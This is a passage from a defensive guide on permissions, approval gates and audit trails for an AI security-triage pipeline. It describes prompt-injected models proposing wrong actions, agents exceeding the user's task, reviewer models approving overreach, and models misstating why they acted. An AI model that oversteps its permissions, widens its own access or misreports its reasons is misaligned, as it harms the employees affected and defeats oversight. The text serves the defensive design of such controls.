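| Read sign-in history | The account in the alert | Last 30 days only | 200 an hour | Read sign-in records |
| Read an email | Messages that staff have reported | Text only, with links and attachments unopened | 200 an hour | Read the folder of reported messages |
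| Close an alert | Low-risk alerts about ordinary accounts | A written rule sets the risk score, not the model | 60 a day | Mark alerts as closed, but not delete them |
| Quarantine a message | Reported messages and exact copies | The mail system keeps the message for 30 days | 50 an hour | Quarantine, but not delete |
| End sessions | The 3,960 ordinary accounts | A recent, successful suspicious sign-in | 20 an hour, and one a day for each person | End sessions on ordinary accounts |
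| Disable an account | The 3,960 ordinary accounts | A recent, successful suspicious sign-in | 5 an hour and 10 a day | Disable ordinary accounts, but not re-enable them |
| Change the sign-in policy | None | None | None | No permission |

With the cap on closing alerts, analysts still read at least 60 of the usual 120 alerts a day, which takes ten hours instead of twenty. The company could raise the cap to save more time, but a steered model could then hide more alerts. The daily limit on sign-outs per person stops an attacker from signing the same employee out every few minutes.

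The company can calculate the worst case from what the credential allows, regardless of what the model is likely to do. If an attacker controls the pipeline's requests for 30 minutes and can make one call a second, an unlimited credential lets them disable 1,800 accounts.

| Limits in force | Accounts disabled in 30 minutes | Administrators among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | Up to 40 |
| A stolen token expires after five minutes, with no other limit | 300 | Up to 40 |
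| The directory protects administrators, but only the gate counts, and a thief goes around it | 1,800 | None |
| Every request meets both the administrator exclusion and the cap of five an hour | 5 | None |

Without limits, a sensible attacker would disable the 40 administrator accounts in the first 40 seconds, leaving nobody who could easily undo the rest. Excluding administrators protects the company's ability to recover, and the cap limits the damage.

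If an attack begins at 2:10 a.m. and staff notice at 8:00, an attacker using a credential with no cap could disable all 4,000 accounts by about 3:17. A cap of five in any 60 minutes would limit the total to 30 by 8:00, and the daily cap would reduce it to ten. The software should count over the previous 60 minutes, because if the count restarts on the hour, an attacker can disable five accounts at 2:59 and five more at 3:00.

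A cap also treats all accounts alike. An attacker could choose five accounts that belong to the finance director, two payroll staff and both engineers on call. The company may want to add these accounts to the protected list, even though their owners aren't administrators.

### Powers to keep out of the pipeline

The pipeline should never be able to change its own permissions, approve its own requests or alter the logs, because these powers would let it undo its own limits.

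Reviewers can easily miss a permission that lets the pipeline change other permissions. Suppose the gate identifies administrators by looking up a group in the directory, and someone lets the pipeline edit groups to tidy up old ones. A steered model could remove an administrator from the group and then disable their account, because the gate would now treat it as an ordinary one. Both permissions look modest when reviewed separately. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing permissions one at a time misses such combinations, as well as agents that have no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access. The paper is theoretical and has no measurements, but the group example doesn't depend on any. The company should treat the gate's rules, the account lists, the playbooks and the groups they rely on as part of the pipeline's permissions, and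 not let the pipeline edit any of them.

Under separation of duties, whoever proposes a sensitive change may not also approve it, so the pipeline may not approve its own proposals. If the company's ticketing system records approval in a field that anyone with editing rights can change, a pipeline with those rights can still approve what it proposes. It needs permission to create tickets, but not to edit them.

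The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical agent with broad write access for installing security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping active approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent can't modify. The pipeline can still send records to the store, provided it can't change or delete them afterwards.

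The pipeline's computer shouldn't hold other credentials either. The PocketOS agent wasn't given the token it used. It found it.

### What strict limits cost

Several research groups have built systems to enforce least privilege for agents whose tasks vary more than the invented company's. Progent puts a rule check between the model and its tools. Shah and Kathrotia explain that a language model drafts and updates the rules, ordinary code applies them to the tool name and values in each call, and a mathematical solver identifies updates that need approval because they would widen the agent's privileges. *Progent* (2025) reports that when its developers tested the system on AgentDojo, they allowed non-sensitive read-only tools everywhere so that agents could gather the information they needed for planning.

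Mellafe Zuvic would reject rules drafted by a model, even in advance, because an injection that corrupts the model's call could also corrupt the rule. Progent's approval step partly addresses this objection. An agent with thousands of possible tasks may have no practical alternative to model-drafted rules, but a person can write all the rules by hand for a pipeline with a handful of actions.

*Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes a competing system, includes a rerun of Progent on AgentDojo with hand-written rules. No attack succeeded against either system. While under attack, agents using Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, and the competing system's completion rates were within two percentage points of these. The similar results are fairly good evidence in Progent's favour because they were reported in a competitor's paper. However, the figures don't show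 how many tasks failed because of the rules, since agents fail some tasks without any rules.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) measures that loss of usefulness more cleanly, though in a very small test. Without an attack, two recent models completed all their banking tasks. Under a strict list of permitted payees, both fell to 80%, because the list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. Both models had already resisted the test's attacks without help, so in this test the list made them less useful without lowering the attack success rate. The invented company would have the same problem with new employees. If it updates its list of ordinary accounts every Sunday, the gate will block actions to protect someone who joined on Monday and fell for a phishing email on Tuesday. To avoid this, the gate should read the list from the directory each time.

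Excess permissions are common enough to justify some of this burden. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published agent skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do, and identified 6,590, nearly one in ten, that can do more than the user's task requires. With its constraints in place, the excess actions that the researchers managed to trigger fell by about 89%, and the agents could still complete their legitimate tasks.

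Two other systems aim to describe permissions precisely. According to Shah and Kathrotia, AC4A arranges an application's resources in a hierarchy and ties an agent's permissions to particular functions or parts of a web page. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope works out which OAuth scopes contain which others, then uses an optimisation program to choose among those that remain, based on an assumed cost for each.

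There may be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. To keep a thief out of Priya's account, the pipeline could either disable the account or end her sessions and reset her password, and neither option's permissions include the other's. Disabling the account locks Priya out until an administrator acts. Resetting her password requires giving the pipeline power over passwords, which an attacker might use to take over accounts. Somebody has to decide which harm is worse before software can choose between the two options.

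*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. At the invented company, a wrongful refusal at night could leave a thief in an account until morning, so the team should review refusals as carefully as actions.

### A permission object for each case

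*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, May 2026) proposes attaching permissions to each case instead of only to the agent. The design is for security teams at financial institutions. Whenever an alert, a chat message or a scheduled job starts work, the software creates a "Security Context". This is a record with twelve fields, including the organisation, the user and role, the data the work may touch, the tools it may call, what started it, and when it expires.

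Every component must then check the record before it retrieves a document, calls a tool, reads or writes memory, or produces a report. If the record is missing, the component refuses. The software can't change the record during the work, though it may pass a narrower version, never a broader one, to a later component. The software logs each refusal and the rule that caused it. The organisation can also write a profile of its procedures and contacts for the model to read, but the profile can't grant permissions.

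For Priya's alert, the record might allow the pipeline to read her sign-ins, quarantine the email and end her sessions, and expire after fifteen minutes. If Tomas asked the same agent a general question about phishing trends, his request would create a different record that allowed no changes. An injected instruction in an old email the agent read while answering him could then do little harm.

The design wouldn't stop every bad action. Fatouros and colleagues acknowledge that a tool call can have valid values and still be based on information an attacker influenced. If Priya's record allows the pipeline to end sessions, and the model names the wrong employee in the correct format, the call may well pass the tool check. Fatouros and colleagues leave such cases to further safeguards, including injection detection, confidence thresholds and human review. Canale's results give reason for caution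 about confidence thresholds, since the models he had fine-tuned reported a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. The record also has no field for a rate cap, so the company would need to keep its counters elsewhere.

Fatouros and colleagues describe a small version that a team could build and a test plan with pass marks. They don't claim to have validated it in production. Refusing when the record is missing is a sound idea and easy to copy, but there is no evidence yet of how often the full design would block legitimate work.

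### When nobody can predict what an agent needs

A serious objection to least privilege is that it assumes a known task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can check the list against the code. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be different. An agent asked to comment on one issue in a software project needs permission to read that issue and post a comment. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent no longer needs permission to post. Software would have to infer the permissions from each request, which may be vague, while the agent's working text already contains material from strangers.

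NIST asked the public much the same question, and it remains open for general-purpose assistants. It is less of a problem for the invented company, because its pipeline receives similar alerts every day and has a short list of responses. If the company can't say what the pipeline needs, it may have defined the model's job too broadly. It could have the model choose among playbooks instead of letting it call any tool.

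Another option is a more flexible gate. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* acknowledges that a plan made in advance will inevitably omit tools that a legitimate run needs, so it has a second model review each refused call and decide whether to allow it. To limit manipulation, this model is not shown what the tools returned. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that relying on a model for enforcement is weak because a model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still leaves 1% for attackers to find. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 100 emails takes little effort. In a security pipeline, it is safer to send refused calls to an analyst.

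The company can also find out what the pipeline needs by granting less than it expects to at first. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that software begin with minimal scopes and request more when necessary. For its first month, the pipeline could have only the two read permissions in the table. It would record what it would have done, and analysts would decide each case as before. At 120 alerts a day, this produces about 3,600 comparisons. Suppose analysts agree with 388 of the model's 400 proposals to end sessions, but only 51 of its 60 proposals to disable an account. The company could then let the pipeline end sessions and leave disabling accounts to analysts while it investigates the nine disagreements.

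A person should make any change that widens the pipeline's permissions. If the pipeline could widen them itself whenever it met a refusal, an attacker could expand its access just by provoking refusals. Good results from a quiet month are also weak evidence of how the model behaves when someone tries to mislead it, so the caps and exclusions should stay even after a perfect record.

Every few months, the company can check which permissions the pipeline has used and remove any it hasn't. The team may want to keep some unused permissions for rare emergencies. Those are usually the most powerful and have the least evidence to support them, so an analyst should hold them instead of the pipeline.

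## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Even if the pipeline has directory permission to disable an ordinary account, the company still has to decide whether the pipeline may do so alone. The company can give standing authorisation for the whole class of actions, or it can require per-action approval, in which a person reviews and approves each change before it runs. Standing authorisation takes no staff time when an alert arrives, but nobody reviews the case before the pipeline acts.

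### Approving a class of changes in advance

IT departments have long authorised routine work in advance as a "standard change". *Change Management*, Metro State University's guide to its own process, lists the criteria as a defined trigger, well-known and proven tasks, authority given in advance, and usually a low risk. *Change types*, the manual for a ServiceNow ticketing product, adds a proven history of success. Such a change doesn't need approval from colleagues or from the board that reviews larger changes.

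People can approve a traditional playbook's actions in advance. Suppose a company's change board approves the rule "when the detection tool confirms a password theft, disable the account named in the alert". The board can read the trigger, the action and how the software finds its target, so it has in effect decided every later case.

The company then lets a model choose between ending the user's sessions and disabling the account. The board has approved both actions, and both have written steps. But nobody has approved disabling Priya's account when ending her sessions would have been enough, or acting on her account instead of that of a colleague with a similar name. The trigger is also no longer defined, because it now includes any text that influences the model's choice. Past success is weaker evidence too, since a new prompt or model version may lead to different choices.

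Anthropic found a similar gap in the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code, where a second model decides whether the agent's actions may go ahead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the second model let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It usually identified the danger but treated earlier or vaguer consent as covering the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

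The company can close most of this gap by authorising only what ordinary code can check:

```text
Standing authorisation: end a user's sessions
Approved by:  Mei Tan, head of security operations, 1 October 2026
Targets:      the 3,960 ordinary accounts
Trigger:      a detection rule recorded a successful suspicious
              sign-in to the target in the past 60 minutes
Ends:         31 December 2026, or on any change to the model,
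              the prompt or the playbook
```

The model still chooses when to act, and Mei Tan hasn't seen its choices. But she has accepted the worst choice the conditions allow, which is to sign out an ordinary employee whose sign-in looked suspicious only because they were on holiday. If she wouldn't accept every outcome the conditions allow, she should narrow the conditions or require approval for each action.

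### Sorting the actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The invented company could apply that advice as follows.

1. Estimate how long a mistake would last, including the time before anybody notices it. If it could last more than an hour, require a person's approval.
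2. Count the most people that one mistaken action could affect. If there are more than ten, require approval even if the action is easy to undo.
3. For the remaining actions, estimate what an attacker could do while a request waits. If minutes matter, use a standing authorisation. If they don't, let the request wait for an analyst unless there are too many to review.

The limits of one hour and ten people are arbitrary, and a hospital would probably choose stricter ones. Urgency comes last because it is the easiest to fake. Phishing emails routinely include false deadlines, and a model that reads the emails may repeat those deadlines.

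| Action | How long a mistake lasts | Most people affected | What an attacker gains from a delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine one message | Up to an hour, if staff check the quarantine hourly | One | The recipient may open the link | Standing authorisation |
| End the user's sessions | A few minutes | One | Continued access to the account | Standing authorisation |
| Disable the account | Until somebody notices and an administrator acts | One | A chance to sign in again with the stolen password | Per-action approval |
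| Change the sign-in policy | Possibly many hours, if administrators can't sign in | 4,000 | Usually little, because narrower actions are available | Per-action approval, and an administrator makes the change |

The same kind of action can need approval in some cases and not in others, depending on its scale. The pipeline may quarantine exact copies of a reported message, but if someone reports a genuine payroll notice by mistake, there could be 4,000 copies. The standing authorisation should therefore cover up to ten copies, and a person should approve anything larger.

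*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) proposes a security system with three tiers of action. The system gathers information automatically, with only a log entry. It carries out reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second model has checked the reasoning. An analyst must click an approval button before it takes any irreversible, high-stakes action.

Two of the company's decisions match these tiers, since ending sessions and quarantining a message are both reversible. Disabling an account is harder to place because it lies somewhere between cutting off a session, which Vallabhaneni and colleagues call reversible, and destroying a credential, which they call irreversible. The sign-in policy is a larger problem for a scheme based on reversibility alone. Because an administrator can restore the old policy, the scheme would let software change it for 4,000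 people with only another model's agreement.

A second rule in the paper, that any configuration change needs human sign-off, would prevent this. That rule is hard to reconcile with automatic containment, which also changes configurations. The paper also classes disconnecting a computer from the network as irreversible, although somebody can reconnect it. Presumably the amount of disruption matters here too, in which case counting the people affected separately would be clearer.

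Two of the paper's other ideas are easy to borrow. Every proposed action comes with a script to reverse it, and the system first tries containment on a simulated copy of the network, which could show that the action would cut off a server everybody depends on. The published evaluation covers detection and speed, but not whether the tiers prevent wrongful containment.

### What a valid approval contains

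Suppose the model proposes disabling Priya's account and Tomas replies "fine, go ahead" in a chat. His reply doesn't specify the action, the account or how long his consent lasts. A valid approval comes from a named person who has seen the exact change and target. It expires, it works once, and it no longer applies if anything about the request changes. Tomas's screen could show this:

```text
Action:        disable account
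Target:        Priya, staff number 2217
Effect:        she cannot sign in to any company system
Evidence:      successful sign-in from a new country at 09:20,
               sixteen minutes after she reported a phishing email
To undo:       an administrator re-enables the account
Requested by:  triage-agent, 09:24
Approver:      Tomas
Expires:       09:39
Uses:          one
```

When Tomas approves, the approval service calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the action, target or any of the other values change. Before the playbook runs, the policy gate calculates the fingerprint again from the actual request. It refuses the request if the codes differ, if the approval has expired or if the pipeline has already used the approval. It also checks that the detection evidence is still valid, because another analyst may have closed the alert as a false alarm in the meantime.

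These conditions prevent some ordinary accidents. Without an expiry time, the pipeline could use a 9:25 approval in the afternoon, after Priya has changed her password and gone back to work. If the approval worked more than once, an automatic retry could lock her out again just after an administrator had restored her access. If the directory doesn't respond, the pipeline should check whether the account is already disabled before it asks Tomas again.

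*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) also recommends tying an approval to the exact action and checking again if the action's values change. The researchers tested what reviewers need to see by having 80 volunteers each make twelve decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions to the agent.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
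|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last gain, from the log to the stated consequence, could be due to chance. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and half the requests they saw were bad, a far higher share than real analysts would see.

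The approval screen should show an action's consequence, because an action can look harmless by itself. A request to disable one engineer's account may have a valid target and good evidence, but if the pipeline disabled the other on-call engineer's account an hour ago, approving it leaves nobody on call. The approver is more likely to notice if the screen shows this. Ordinary code should generate that warning from the directory and the staff rota, because an attacker may have influenced the model's summary.

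Approval prompts in existing tools are often much less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Similarly, Tomas couldn't tell from "Run playbook 14 on user 2217" what the playbook would do.

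### Why silence must count as refusal

Tomas will sometimes be asleep, at lunch or busy with another case. If the pipeline treated his silence as consent, an attacker could get an action approved just by keeping him from answering, whether by striking at 2:10 a.m., burying the request among a hundred others or getting his account disabled first. The log would also record the change as approved when no person had approved it.

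NIST's catalogue of security controls applies the same principle to system changes generally. The older wording in Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control* requires software that highlights late approvals and blocks the change until it is approved. The control also covers emergency changes, so these need authorisation too.

Counting silence as refusal can leave a thief with a working password, so the company needs a plan for unanswered requests. A request could go to a second analyst after five minutes and expire after fifteen. It should then be logged as expired, not as refused by Tomas. The pipeline can still do anything that a standing authorisation covers. In Priya's case, it would have ended her sessions before requesting approval to disable her account.

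### When one agent approves another's request

Separation of duties works between people because the approver has independent judgement and something to lose. A second AI agent may have neither. If both agents read the same phishing email, the same text can mislead both. If each agent accepts 10% of bad proposals, both will accept only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but close to 10% if the same proposals fool both. An attacker who controls the computer that runs both agents can have one approve the other's requests.

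Anthropic tried to make its reviewing model more independent by showing it only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic also reviews a task when one agent hands it to another, because the second agent receives the instruction as though a user had written it, which makes everything that follows look authorised.

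This design depends on a user's request, and the invented company's pipeline has none when an alert arrives at night. A reviewing model could compare the proposed action with the standing authorisation, but the policy gate already does that with ordinary code. Hossain and colleagues tested a similar check that used no language model. Their software tracked where data had come from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions or lacked enough evidence. With the check, one agent carried out an unauthorised action in 6 of 120 runs with planted attacks, down from 52. It also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 out of 120 instead of 104.

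The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. A second model can reasonably filter out bad proposals before Tomas sees them, but its agreement shouldn't count as his approval, because nobody can hold it accountable for the result.

Two names on a change don't guarantee separation of duties, because one person can act through an agent. If Tomas tells an agent to propose a new sign-in policy and then approves the proposal, the log shows a request from an agent and approval from a person, but Tomas initiated the request and approved it. When a request begins with a person, the approval gate should require a different person to approve it.

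### What review costs and what it catches

In its trial month, the company's pipeline proposed about two account disablements a day. Suppose a phishing campaign raises this to twelve, and 95% of the proposals are correct. If the pipeline carried them all out, it would wrongly lock out about four people a week. (A cap of ten a day would reduce this slightly.) If only 85% were correct, matching the agreement rate in the trial, it would wrongly lock out nearly thirteen people a week.

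Reviewing twelve proposals at three minutes each takes Tomas 36 minutes a day. If all 120 daily alerts led to a proposed action and he had to review every one, he would need six hours, most of it spent on actions that are easy to undo. That would use up much of the time the company hoped to save.

The benefit depends on how many mistakes the analyst catches. The lower two rates below come from experiments on other tasks, so they indicate a range and don't predict how well the analyst would do.

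| Share of wrong proposals caught | Wrongful disablements prevented each week | Review time for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 4.2 | 1 hour |
| 76%, as with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study | 3.2 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study of paid testers | 0.6 | More than 7 hours |

Reviewers also refuse good proposals. With the best screen, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers turned down 14% of legitimate requests. If Tomas did the same, he would refuse about 1.6 correct disablements a day, more than the total number of wrong ones. He would probably do better in his own job, but the company should count these refusals too, since each could leave a thief with a working password.

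#### How often people approve without checking

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

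This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because they are asked so often. But the testers had no project of their own to protect, and the company published the study to support a change to its product. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic has also published two figures for how often Claude Code users accept permission prompts in ordinary use: 93% in its earlier post and 97% in the August 2026 post. Both concern prompts from a coding tool, such as requests to run a command or edit a file. Neither figure proves that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of the invented company's proposals if 95% of them were correct. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which is more informative. People seem more willing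 to object to a whole plan than to one command, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

Fatigue may not be the only reason people keep approving an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that habit and pressure to deliver work can also contribute, so a manager shouldn't take repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust. Some users stop reviewing actions altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had let the agent act without approval prompts.

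Fewer approval requests don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's eighteen actions went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of those seven. Another group first set rules for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

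The two approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because people in the second group saw only the prompts their own rules produced. But these people decided very little in advance, since they chose "ask" 81% of the time. A person had approved 90% of the excessive actions that went through. A company that marks every action "needs approval" makes the same mistake, because it leaves every decision to whoever is on shift.

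#### Whether analysts do better

People can over-trust an AI system even when they aren't tired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. If Tomas has to write a paragraph to refuse a disablement but can approve it with one click, the company is encouraging him to approve.

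Training or professional background may make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point had an estimated 8% chance of following wrong advice on an easy identification task, compared with 18% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-trust, or none, in studies where experts did realistic tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that did find over-trust used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome.

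This is a good reason not to apply the 13.6% directly to Tomas. But analysts' habits can change as they get used to a tool. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes analysts who at first checked all of an AI assistant's suggestions by hand. As it proved accurate, they began to step in only when they thought it necessary. That may be a sensible use of their time, but it also means they are checking less when the assistant eventually makes a mistake.

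### Waiting for a person or acting at once

The main argument against per-action approval is that the delay gives attackers time to act. In five minutes, an attacker in Priya's mailbox can copy messages or set up a rule that forwards her mail. The argument for it is that automation can also do damage. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, in a passage from its 2025 guidance quoted in ContraForce's *How MSSPs Can Implement the New CISA Guidance for SIEM and SOAR*, warns that badly configured automation may mistake regular behaviour for an incident and isolate the user. The guidance also warns that automation may get in the way of the people handling an incident. An analyst who signs in to thirty systems at 3 a.m. to investigate an attack, for example, could be locked out because that activity resembles an attacker's.

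The company can compare the two harms. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed disablement is correct, *A* the harm a thief does while the request waits, *L* the harm of a wrongful lockout, and *c* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches. Leaving aside the reviewer's own time and mistaken refusals, waiting is worthwhile when:

(1 − *p*) × *c* × *L* > *p* × *A*

With *p* at 95% and *c* at 76%, waiting for approval is worthwhile only if a wrongful lockout is at least 25 times as harmful as giving a thief the extra minutes. For an ordinary employee, it often isn't, so the calculation seems to favour disabling the account immediately.

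Ending the user's sessions first makes the wait less dangerous, because the thief has to sign in again. If this cuts the expected harm by nine tenths, waiting is worthwhile once the lockout is 2.5 times as harmful as the delay. The value of *p* also varies by account. Attackers who try to steer the model will pick valuable targets, such as the finance director on the day of a large payment. If a proposal against that account has only an even chance of being correct, waiting is worthwhile once the lockout is about 1.3 times as harmful as the delay.

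The length of the wait also matters. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that supposedly includes human approval, but they timed only the stages up to the recommendation appearing on the analyst's screen. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about 33 seconds to decide with the best screen, and the company allows Tomas three minutes. Approval therefore takes minutes when an analyst is on duty but can take hours at night, so the company has to decide whether to pay someone to be on call.

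During the day, the pipeline should end the sessions at once and ask an analyst before it disables the account. At night, it should also end the sessions at once, but wake whoever is on call to ask about the account. If the company can't staff night cover, Mei Tan could sign a separate standing authorisation for disabling ordinary accounts between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The gate's evidence requirements and caps would still apply, and the authorisation would exclude the finance director, payroll staff and on-call engineers. An attacker could still choose to strike at night, and some employees would wake up locked out. But Mei Tan would have accepted that risk in advance and under her own name, which would not be true if the pipeline went ahead because nobody answered. She should not sign until the team has explained the nine disagreements from the trial month.

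## Recording who and what caused each action

Mei Tan's signature on a standing authorisation is useful later only if somebody can connect it to the changes the pipeline made under it. The directory's log isn't enough to do this, because the directory receives only a token and a request. The company has to combine records from several systems.

After any change, an investigator should be able to find out what changed, which software changed it, which model output led to it, which rule allowed it, and which person approved it or which standing authorisation covered it. Three controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, cover parts of this. AU-3 requires audit records to include the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved. AU-12 requires a system's components to be able to produce these records. AU-10, on non-repudiation, requires "irrefutable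 evidence" that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed an action. US federal agencies must follow the catalogue, and many other organisations adopt it voluntarily.

| Question | Where the investigator finds the answer | NIST control |
|---|---|---|
| What changed, and did the change succeed? | The target system's own entry | AU-3 |
| Which software made the change? | The target system's own entry | AU-3 |
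| Which model output led to it? | The record of the model call | AU-3, but only as the "source" of an event |
| Which rule allowed it? | The policy gate's decision | An optional extension of AU-3 |
| Who stood behind it? | The approval or standing authorisation | AU-10 |

AU-12 applies to every row because the gate, the approval service and the directory all have to produce records. A company that checked only the directory's records against AU-3 could pass and still be unable to answer the last three questions.

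### One disabled account in five records

In Priya's case, the pipeline has already ended her sessions and now proposes disabling her account. The records of that second action could look like this:

```text
1. ALERT                    written by the detection tool
   Case:           7731
   Time:           2026-10-06 09:20:41 UTC
   Rule:           sign-in from new country, version 12
   Account:        staff number 2217
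   Sign-in:        successful

2. MODEL CALL               written by the pipeline's code
   Case:           7731
   Time:           09:23:50
   Software:       triage-agent, version 3.2
   Model:          supplier, name and exact version
   Prompt:         template 14
   Input:          fingerprint 9c1e...
   Output:         fingerprint 47ab...
   Proposal:       disable account, staff number 2217
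   Stated reason:  foreign sign-in after reported phishing email

3. GATE DECISION            written by the policy gate
   Case:           7731
   Time:           09:24:02
   Model output:   fingerprint 47ab...
   Rule:           disable ordinary account, version 5
   Checks:         ordinary account, yes
                   suspicious sign-in in past 60 minutes, yes
                   accounts disabled in past 60 minutes, 0
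   Decision:       needs a person's approval
   Request:        fingerprint b20d...

4. APPROVAL                 written by the approval service
   Case:           7731
   Time:           09:31:12
   Request:        fingerprint b20d...
   Approver:       tomas
   Decision:       approved, one use, expires 09:39

5. ACCOUNT CHANGE           written by the directory
   Case:           7731
   Time:           09:31:15
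   Caller:         triage-agent, acting for tomas
   Action:         disable account
   Account:        staff number 2217
   Result:         success
```

The case number is the correlation identifier, a reference number copied into every log record in the same chain of events. An investigator can use it to start from Priya's disabled account and find the other four records with one search. Ending her sessions was a separate action under the same case number, with its own model output and gate decision, so fingerprints are needed to tell the two actions apart. Record 3 repeats the fingerprint of the output in record 2, and record 4 repeats the fingerprint of the request in record 3, so Tomas's approval applies only to the request to disable the account.

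The fifth record names both Tomas and the agent because the token identified them in its `sub` and `act` fields. It includes the case number only if the directory accepts a reference from the caller and saves it. If a target system doesn't do this, the playbook should log the request number the system returns beside the case number.

The clocks also have to agree. Three seconds separate the approval from the change, so if the directory's clock ran five seconds slow, the log would show the pipeline disabling Priya's account before Tomas had approved it. This is why one of AU-12's extensions specifies a time-correlated trail across the whole system.

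Logs from existing agents often lack basic information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed recorded agent runs through software that checks sequences of events against rules. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the software couldn't check whether an action had been approved beforehand. It could only flag types of action that are generally risky.

#### Recording the model call

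Mei Tan's authorisation ends when the model, the prompt or the playbook changes, so the pipeline should log the exact model version that answered. Suppliers often let customers request a model by a general name that later points to a newer version, and a log with only that name would not show whether the authorisation still applied.

The input fingerprint should cover the exact text the pipeline sent to the model. In a tool-calling agent, that text may differ a lot from the case's full history, because the software summarises older material to make room. In a test cited by Shah and Kathrotia, such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If an agent disables an on-call engineer's account despite an instruction never to do so, the investigator needs to know whether the text sent to the model still included that instruction. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording what each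 summary kept and dropped, along with a fingerprint of the full transcript.

The pipeline's code should also label where each piece of the input came from. In the replay study, one check relied on source labels inside the text. Planting a single false line made it miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. An attacker can write "source: internal monitoring" in an email, but can't change a label that the code attaches when it fetches the email.

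Even an exact copy of the input may not include everything that influenced the output, because some servers keep a model's working state between requests to save computing time. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests on seven families of openly available models in which state left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text. They expect the problem mainly in long sessions that keep this state after an attempt is abandoned. The invented company can avoid it by starting a new session for every alert.

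### Why the model's stated reason isn't the cause

Record 2 includes the model's reason, "foreign sign-in after reported phishing email". This is good evidence that the model wrote those words, but weaker evidence of why it chose to disable the account. A model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates the proposal, and the two need not have the same cause. A sentence in the phishing email might have steered the model towards Priya, and the model could still have given the foreign sign-in as its reason. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the surrounding code write every record.

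The model's reason for proposing an action is also different from the reason the action ran. The account was disabled because a detection rule had recorded a successful sign-in, the gate's conditions held, Tomas approved the request and the directory accepted the token. An investigator can check each of these without trusting the model's explanation. If the model had given a nonsensical reason for the same proposal, it would still have passed the gate, although Tomas might have refused it.

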